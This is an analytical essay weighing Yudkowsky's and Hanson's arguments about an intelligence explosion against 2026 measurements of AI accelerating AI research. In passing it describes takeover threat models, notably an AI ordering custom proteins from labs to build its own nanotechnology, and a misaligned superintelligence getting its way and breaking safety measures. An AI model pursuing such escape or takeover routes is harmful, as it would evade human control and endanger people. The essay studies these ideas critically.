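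He is right that a familiar kind of loop can be dangerous at an unfamiliar speed, but the bomb does not show that AI's loop would be fast. Vinding's *When Machines Improve Machines* quotes Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon, who write that a self-improving machine "improves the intelligence that does the improving". Even if it does, how fast it improves still depends on how much of the work is thinking.

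Chollet wrote that brains "were never a significant bottleneck" in designing AI. Yudkowsky imagines AI researchers who think 1,000 times faster and can use computers but can't run new physics or biology experiments. He guesses that progress might be 50 times faster rather than 1,000, since the researchers would have to wait for their programs to run.

In a project that consists of thinking and waiting for experiments, thinking 1,000 times faster gives a 50-fold speedup only if waiting takes less than 2 percent of the original time. If waiting takes 10 percent, the speedup is about 10, and at 20 percent it is about 5. Yudkowsky expects the researchers to choose smaller experiments that finish sooner, which would help, but he has no data to support the 50-fold figure. Still, even a fivefold speedup would be enough to refute Chollet's claim.

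The 2013 paper has better evidence that thinking is often the bottleneck. Most laboratories shut down at night so that their researchers can sleep. But astronomers and particle physicists schedule every minute on their instruments, and Yudkowsky concedes that astronomers who thought twice as fast might gain little because they would still have to wait for telescope time. He also accepts that new instruments take time to build, and that this might slow an AI's growth as delayed neutrons slowed Fermi's reactor. He expects the delay to be short because the AI, which he pictures as a high-speed civilization trapped in a box with slow internet access, would work hard to get around it.

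### What Go and chess show

Yudkowsky's favorite example in the 2017 reply is AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned Go by playing against itself, without studying any human games. In three days it surpassed everything people had learned about Go over centuries. He uses it to argue against the premise that no single agent can get much further on a problem than civilization has, and asks why that premise should hold for building AI if it fails for Go.

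One answer is that Go provides quick and exact feedback. The rules are complete, a computer can play millions of games, and each game ends in a definite result. A new idea for an AI system usually has to be built and tested, and people may disagree about whether the result is better. Theoretical mathematics is more like Go, because a proof is either valid or not, and Yudkowsky describes it as limited only by how fast people think. So AlphaGo Zero refutes the general premise, but it doesn't show how quickly an AI could outdo civilization at research that depends on slow or ambiguous experiments.

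His chess example is weaker. In 1999 Garry Kasparov played one game over the internet against "the World", a team of more than 50,000 people. Four young chess stars coordinated the team, and about 5,000 people voted on a typical move. Kasparov won after four months and 62 moves. Yudkowsky concluded that people combine their brainpower inefficiently, because Kasparov, with about 10^14 synapses, had beaten a team with about 10^18.

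But Kasparov had been reading the World's forum, where his opponents discussed their plans. Yudkowsky added a note to the 2013 paper saying that this "weakens the degree of evidence substantially". He used the game again in the 2017 reply without the caveat. The game also shows that groups gain something by cooperating, since by Yudkowsky's account the World played far better than its best individual members.

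The chess example was part of a broader argument that civilization applies little of its brainpower to any one problem. Few people are scientists, and those who are must sleep, spend years in school, and explain their ideas in words instead of copying them directly into other brains. Seven billion people, each with 10^11 neurons, 1,000 synapses per neuron and 100 firings per second, together perform about 10^26 operations per second, seemingly far more than any single AI. If 7,000 of them worked on a problem for eight hours a day, they would supply about 2 × 10^19 operations per second on average, less than a millionth of the total.

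Those brains aren't well suited to the work either. Yudkowsky notes that the chess program Deep Rybka 3 was far stronger than Kasparov but used only 2.8 billion operations per second, compared with the roughly 10^16 he assumes for a brain. He suspects that a moderately well-funded project could buy enough computing power to match what civilization effectively applies to AI research.

I find it plausible that the usable figure is far below 10^26, but he never estimates how far. Yudkowsky also raises an objection on Hanson's behalf, that an AI might have to spend most of its computing power earning a living, as people do. He replies that an AI could earn money with a small part of its capacity. But if many AIs could do the same work, competition would drive down the pay. He answers that one AI would be well ahead of the rest, which is a large part of what he and Hanson disagree about.

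### Hanson's outside view

Unlike Chollet, Hanson expects AI to bring a dramatic break from past growth rates. But he also thinks tools have been improving one another all along. In "Fund UberTool?", which opens the book of his debate with Yudkowsky, Hanson describes cycles in which one tool helps improve a second, the second helps improve a third, and so on back to the first. Such cycles contribute to growth, and some sets of tools are especially good at improving each other.

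To forecast what AI will do, Hanson takes the "outside view", which means looking at the record of similar past cases instead of the details of the present one. In IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity*, he divides economic history into three eras:

| Era | Time for the economy to double | Doublings in the era |
|---|---|---|
| Hunting | about 250,000 years | 9 |
| Farming | about 900 years | 7 |
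| Industry | about 15 years | 10 so far |

Each change of era made growth 60 to 250 times faster. Hanson infers that another change might be due, after which the economy would double in a week to a month, though by his own figures it should be three weeks to three months. His earlier paper *Long-term growth as a sequence of exponential modes* (1998) had suggested a doubling time "measured in days, not years".

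He also proposes a mechanism for faster growth. Improving one part of an economy soon brings diminishing returns, but labor earns about two-thirds of all income in rich countries, and no one can manufacture skilled workers. If software could do most mental work as well as people, companies could copy workers as needed, and growth would speed up even if the software never became smarter than a human. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023), a review of the arguments, concludes that explosive growth is plausible if AI can broadly replace human labor, but that high confidence is unwarranted, partly because physical bottlenecks might hold production back.

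Yudkowsky objects that Hanson's trends came from human brains and need not continue once the brains change. He borrows this argument from the economist Robert Lucas. Economists had observed that unemployment was low when inflation was high, and in the 1970s the Federal Reserve accepted more inflation to try to reduce unemployment. Employers and workers came to expect the inflation, and the relationship shifted. Lucas concluded that forecasters need to understand the underlying causes of such a relationship, called microfoundations, because a change in policy can alter it.

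As an extreme case, Yudkowsky imagines a mind running a million times faster than a human. It would do a year's thinking in 31 seconds, and in about 21 hours it would experience as much time as passed between Socrates's birth and Alan Turing's death. It would be odd to expect such minds to take the usual eighteen months to double computing power just because human engineers did.

Yudkowsky also complains that people who take the outside view, which means predicting from similar past cases, choose different cases and get different answers. Ray Kurzweil, the futurist, extends Moore's law, while Hanson looks at economic eras. One online commenter compared AI to prophecies of a new world, which have never come true. Psychologists have shown that the outside view works well for predicting when someone will finish their Christmas shopping, a task that changes little from year to year. Hanson's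 record, however, contains only two well-documented changes of era, and neither involved new kinds of minds.

I think Yudkowsky is right that these trends can't be trusted once minds change. But Lucas's argument shows only that an old curve may fail, which doesn't tell us what the new one will look like. Yudkowsky believes that faster, larger and better-designed minds all push growth "way up", and he admits that his model makes only vague, qualitative predictions. Hanson worries that theories about an unfamiliar future are easy to invent, so he thinks they should first prove useful on cases where we have data. Yudkowsky proposes building a model that fits all the historical growth curves at once. Such a model would meet Hanson's demand, but the 2013 paper doesn't provide one.

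Hanson's forecast accounts for more workers, and to some extent faster ones, but leaves out better-designed minds. When Yudkowsky pointed out such omissions, Hanson replied that leaving a factor out of a model did not mean he considered it negligible. Yudkowsky agreed but said that in this case the omissions made the forecast predictably too low.

### One AI or the whole economy?

Hanson and Yudkowsky both expect growth to speed up enormously, but Hanson expects the whole economy to accelerate together, while Yudkowsky expects one AI project to pull ahead of everyone else.

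Yudkowsky argues that although knowledge helps produce more knowledge, the most advanced country doesn't leave the others further behind, because knowledge spreads between countries. When he wrote, China's economy was growing about 8 percent a year and Australia's about 3, because China could import what richer countries had already learned. Chimpanzees, by contrast, fell further behind hominids because the genes that improved hominid brains did not spread to them.

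Whether AI progress would be local therefore depends partly on whether improvements spread like knowledge or stay put like genes. Yudkowsky describes two extremes. At the local extreme, a few secretive projects use such different designs that one AI's improvements are useless to another. At the global extreme, AIs are similar enough to trade improvements, and their owners earn more by selling an innovation than by keeping it, as a novelist does by selling books.

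Yudkowsky leans toward the local outcome, mainly because he expects very large and fast returns. If a discovery led to superintelligence in five seconds, a rival would be unlikely to make the same discovery in that time. He calls this scenario too extreme even for him, but thinks a week's lead could become decisive if progress surged near the end. He gives less weight to differences between AI designs, and says he took Hanson's view more seriously because chess programs improved faster after people began to share their code.

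Hanson considers such a surge very unlikely. In his 2016 book *The Age of Em*, he compared it to the plot of a super-villain comic book. He argued that the overall design of AI systems had made only a modest difference in 60 years of research, and that progress in algorithms seemed to follow progress in hardware. *Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em* (Muehlhauser, 2016) reproduces the passage. Muehlhauser called Hanson one of the best-informed critics of a local intelligence explosion, but agreed with a reader that the works Hanson cites are often less conclusive than he makes them sound.

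The disagreement is largely about how much progress comes in large jumps. According to AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, Hanson might change his mind if he saw sudden innovations that greatly improved a system's performance, or important differences in design between human brains and those of other primates. Without such a jump, a project would have to get ahead through many small improvements, which would give rivals time to copy them. I think Hanson has the stronger argument here. Software is at least as easy to copy as other knowledge, so a project can keep its lead only through secrecy, incompatible designs, or gains so fast that rivals copy them too late.

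A global takeoff could still leave people behind. In Yudkowsky's version, AIs trade improvements with one another, while humans are like a poor country whose laws keep out foreign investment. An AI could install a better algorithm from another AI, but there would be no easy way to install it in a human brain.

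## How has the argument changed since 2013, and how has it fared against AI progress?

After 2013, Yudkowsky gave self-improvement a smaller part in his argument. In the 2017 reply to Chollet, which MIRI published, he said he would now ask a broader question about "capability gain", meaning how much more powerful a thinking system becomes with more resources and further optimization. Recursive self-improvement was "only one input" into it. His example was Go, where programs had recently improved very fast without anything he would call a "seed AI". He had coined that term in 1998 for a program slightly better than people at solving problems, which would then start designing better AIs.

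This makes his forecast easier to defend, but it also changes the contrast with civilization. People designed the Go programs, which then learned quickly within that fixed design without using their gains to improve it.

Yudkowsky's 2022 essay "AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities" starts from AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo Zero that needed only about a day to surpass human knowledge of Go. He concludes that a general AI "will not be upper-bounded by human ability or human learning speed", and adds that a smarter mind could learn from much less evidence than people need. There is a theoretical limit to how much a mind can learn from a given amount of evidence, because one bit of information can eliminate at most half of the probability spread over the competing hypotheses. But that limit is very high, since twenty bits are enough to pick one hypothesis out of a million.

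Further down the list, he writes that fast capability gains "seem likely" and could break many safety measures at once. He again cites human evolution as a precedent. Natural selection shaped people to leave descendants, and their behavior served that end fairly well until a burst of new technology, including contraception. The point depends on how fast ability rises, so it applies equally if human engineers cause the rise.

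*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), which Yudkowsky wrote with Nate Soares, MIRI's president, relies on self-improvement even less. Its main argument is that developers grow an AI by adjusting billions of numbers until it performs well, without understanding what the numbers do, so nobody can choose what the AI ends up wanting. The book argues that an AI far smarter than humanity that wants something else will get its way. An intelligence explosion is one route to such an AI, but the argument would also hold if companies reached it by training a bigger model every year. An explosion would change how much warning people get and how many mistakes they can correct along the way.

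### Protein folding and the race between companies

The 2013 paper contains a scenario specific enough to compare with later events. Yudkowsky imagines an AI that has used up the quick gains in software and computing power and is by then smart enough to predict the shapes proteins fold into. It emails DNA sequences to laboratories that make proteins to order, some within 72 hours, and uses the proteins to build molecular factories. "Shortly afterward" it has its own nanotechnology and starts making much faster processors.

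DeepMind largely solved structure prediction for single proteins in 2020 with AlphaFold 2, a specialized program that had no general intelligence and did not improve itself. Yudkowsky counts this in his favor. In "AGI Ruin" he recalls critics asking how even a superintelligence could solve protein folding without planet-sized supercomputers, and says this objection has become less common since AlphaFold 2. He is right that the problem did not require computers on that scale, since DeepMind trained the program in a few weeks on the equivalent of 100 to 200 graphics chips.

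The rest of the sequence has not followed. Six years later, biologists use AlphaFold routinely and can design some new proteins with AI, but nobody has built the molecular factories. Predicting the shape of an existing protein is much easier than designing a set of proteins that assemble into a working machine. In the scenario a superhuman AI does the designing, so AlphaFold hardly tests that step. But the lack of factories does show that success at structure prediction was a poor sign of how close the next milestone was.

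Yudkowsky also leaned toward expecting one project to pull far ahead of the rest, and so far none has. In October, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra shared first place on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests of AI ability into one score. Google's Gemini 4 Argon was close behind with 166, level with another Anthropic model, Claude Fable 5.1. The best downloadable models matched the cybersecurity scores that the leading closed models had reached six or seven months earlier. In November, Anthropic moved ahead when Claude Fable 5.2 scored a record 174, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*.

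This looks more like Hanson's picture of rivals who keep up by copying and making similar discoveries. But the scores cover released models, and the companies have stronger ones in-house. Yudkowsky also expected the decisive lead to open up near the end, when progress surged. If progress speeds up so that the leader improves twice as fast, a six-month lead gives it as much of an advantage as a one-year lead did before.

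### How much AI speeds up AI research

Companies now measure how much of their research AI does. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) reports that by mid-August the company's research organization was running 3.1 eight-hour workdays of AI agents for every workday of human labor. (An agent is an AI system that carries out a many-step task by itself.) Some teams had held office hours to help colleagues fix failing experiments. Attendance fell as researchers took those problems to agents, and one team stopped holding them.

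In a second report in November, OpenAI looked at the tasks its researchers give to agents. Among tasks that would take a person two to four hours, agents completed an estimated 46 percent unaided in October, up from 23 percent in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the figure rose from 13 to 35 percent (The Rundown AI, *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks*, 2026). The mix of tasks changed over those months, so part of the gain may come from researchers learning what to delegate. Success also varied widely with the kind of work. Agents succeeded at 79 percent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but failed at 75 percent of those that involved writing code for serving models to users (Udinmwen, *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, 2026).

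These figures describe people doing research with AI. As of the September report, people still set the priorities and judged which results to pursue, and high-level planning made up a tiny part of what the agents wrote. The November interviews contain a hint of something closer to self-improvement. Researchers said that people had come up with the ideas they discussed behind GPT-6 Astra, but that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, had helped generate key insights for training that model's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra.

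Epoch AI, the research group behind the capabilities index, tested judgment more directly by giving models tasks from its own work, such as planning research projects and drafting short articles. In October the two leading models earned 65 percent of the available credit on average, according to *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026). By November, Fable 5.2 had reached 82 percent. Yet *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of the six models in that round met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task. In research tasks the models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempt and had trouble picking out the important findings. They also preferred their own output to better human work, which is a serious weakness in a system that must judge which version of itself is better.

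The overall speedup of research is harder to measure. *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a small randomized trial by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. Participants had eight hours of working time to make a training script run faster, with help from either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. The group with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to get as far as the other group got in eight, a 1.8-fold speedup. The trial is a clean comparison of two AI assistants, but it covers only a single well-defined task with people in charge.

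The best evidence about an entire company is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). A METR team spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's internal test results, computing power, staffing and surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees. According to The Rundown AI, the study's main result was that Anthropic's models were improving 1.9 times as fast as before on well-defined tasks, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) adds that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyzes the benchmarks, and drops to 1.4 when the data include other companies' models.

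METR tentatively attributed about 80 percent of the current acceleration to AI. Readers cannot check that figure, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. If the figure is roughly right, it is the first good measurement of the loop that Yudkowsky and Hanson argued about in 2008, in which AI helps to build better AI and the rate of improvement rises. The loop still depends on human researchers, so AI is not yet improving itself.

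Yudkowsky predicted that a self-improving AI would "either flatline or blow up". Anthropic's AI-assisted research has done neither. He could fairly reply that people still make the important decisions and their reaction times slow the process, so the prediction remains open for an AI that works alone. But there has already been a stage before that point in which AI helps a good deal and growth remains manageable, and his 2013 scenario for an intelligence explosion includes nothing like it.

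### Algorithms or hardware?

Yudkowsky ranked better-designed minds above larger or faster ones, but for most of the following decade AI improved more through increases in size than through better design. In "Algorithmic progress in language models" (2024), Anson Ho and colleagues estimated that better algorithms had halved the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance about every eight months since 2012. They also found that growth in computing power had contributed even more to the improvement in performance.

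Gains from algorithms and gains from hardware are hard to separate. A better algorithm makes each chip more valuable, so companies buy more chips. Yudkowsky saw the same Jevons pattern in hominid brains. Bogaart and colleagues report that the AI computing capacity added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Some algorithms are also clearly useful only in very large models, so developers could not have found them without the hardware.

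The recent acceleration fits Yudkowsky's ranking better. METR is confident that faster growth in the computing power used to train models does not explain it. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, calculates how much more algorithms must therefore be contributing. If algorithms and computing power used to contribute equally, and total progress doubles while computing power grows at its old rate, algorithms must contribute three times as much as before. If algorithms used to contribute two-thirds of the progress, they must contribute two and a half times as much. Cotra uses a range of two to three times to allow for uncertainty about the speedup.

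Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. Cotra assumes that labor and experiments matter equally, so the speed of algorithmic progress grows with the square root of labor, and tripling it takes nine times the labor. The full range for the increase in labor is then four to nine times. Good ideas also run out sooner when people look for them faster, which brings Cotra's rough estimate to ten times, meaning an Anthropic researcher would do ten days' work in a day. The company's staff informally estimate their own speedup at about twelve times.

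If those figures are right, a tenfold increase in research labor has only doubled the pace of progress. Skeptics of an intelligence explosion can cite that gap. Cotra draws the opposite conclusion, because the labor now comes from AI and grows as AI improves. If the acceleration compounds, Cotra's simple extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

### Estimating the reinvestment factor

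Whether the acceleration will compound depends on something close to Yudkowsky's k, and economists have a way to estimate it. The usual starting point is a model of technological progress that Charles Jones published in 1995. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* sets out the version for AI. Let A be the efficiency of AI software, meaning how much research labor it delivers per unit of computing power. With computing power C, the total labor is L = C × A, and efficiency grows at the rate

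dA/dt = δ × L^λ × A^(1−β).

Here δ is how productive each researcher is. The exponent λ is at most 1, because researchers working at the same time duplicate some of each other's work. The number β is above 0 and measures how much harder ideas become to find as the easy ones run out. Replacing L with C × A gives

dA/dt = δ × C^λ × A^(1+λ−β).

With computing power held fixed, growth is faster than exponential if λ is greater than β and slower if λ is less than β. The ratio λ/β therefore corresponds to k, with the same threshold at 1. It is the number of times software efficiency doubles each time total research effort doubles.

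In "How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?" (2025), Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden of Forethought put this ratio between 0.4 and 3.6, with a median of 1.2. The median is just above the threshold, but much of the range lies below it. They thought an explosion driven by software alone had about a 60 percent chance of compressing more than three years of AI progress into one year, and about a 20 percent chance of compressing more than ten.

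The model leaves out better-designed minds, the part Yudkowsky considers most important. Its variable A measures efficiency, so growth in A only produces more AI workers of the same quality. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* calls the result a "labour explosion" and treats it as something of a lower bound, since an AI could also work on becoming smarter.

A second omission points the other way. The equation leaves out computing power, so extra labor is useful in it even if nobody can run more experiments. "Will compute bottlenecks prevent an intelligence explosion?" (2025), by Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu, examines whether labor can substitute for computing power in AI research, using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. In their baseline model it can, so a large increase in AI researchers could keep progress accelerating on a fixed stock of chips.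 Their other model takes into account that useful experiments have to grow along with the largest AI systems. In that model, labor and computing power complement each other, and a shortage of chips would hold back progress however many researchers there were. The same data therefore support either answer, depending on how large experiments have to be.

Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, argues that METR's findings count against the most extreme bottleneck view, on which extra labor barely helps unless computing power grows faster. The findings do not test the milder view, which Davidson finds more plausible, that computing power will cap the speedup at several times today's pace. METR saw no obvious bottleneck in the next twelve months, though Anthropic redacted its analysis of several possible ones. Davidson now considers an intelligence explosion more likely, but "far from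 inevitable".

Other forecasters revised their predictions further. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expect that, barring a deliberate slowdown, an AI company will reach the point in 2027 where it would rather lose all its human researchers than its AI ones. In August, even the one who expected this soonest gave it only an even chance of happening before 2029.

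Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan doubt that such a milestone would resolve much. In "The missing quadrant in responses to AI" (November 2026), they expect AI to keep improving quickly and take the automation of AI research seriously, but they argue that the pace of AI's effects will depend on people and organizations, which change slowly. That is mainly a claim about society outside the laboratory. An AI company is a single organization with strong reasons to reorganize, and OpenAI's researchers changed how they work within a few months.

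They also see a "growing chasm" between how well AI does on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones, and this applies inside the laboratory too. METR's estimate of the speedup at Anthropic comes mostly from tasks with checkable answers, and Epoch's models did worst where they had to judge what mattered. If choosing what to research next stays difficult for AI, people will remain part of the self-improvement loop and limit its speed. But one researcher OpenAI interviewed had "no confidence" that humans would stay better than AI at coming up with ideas.
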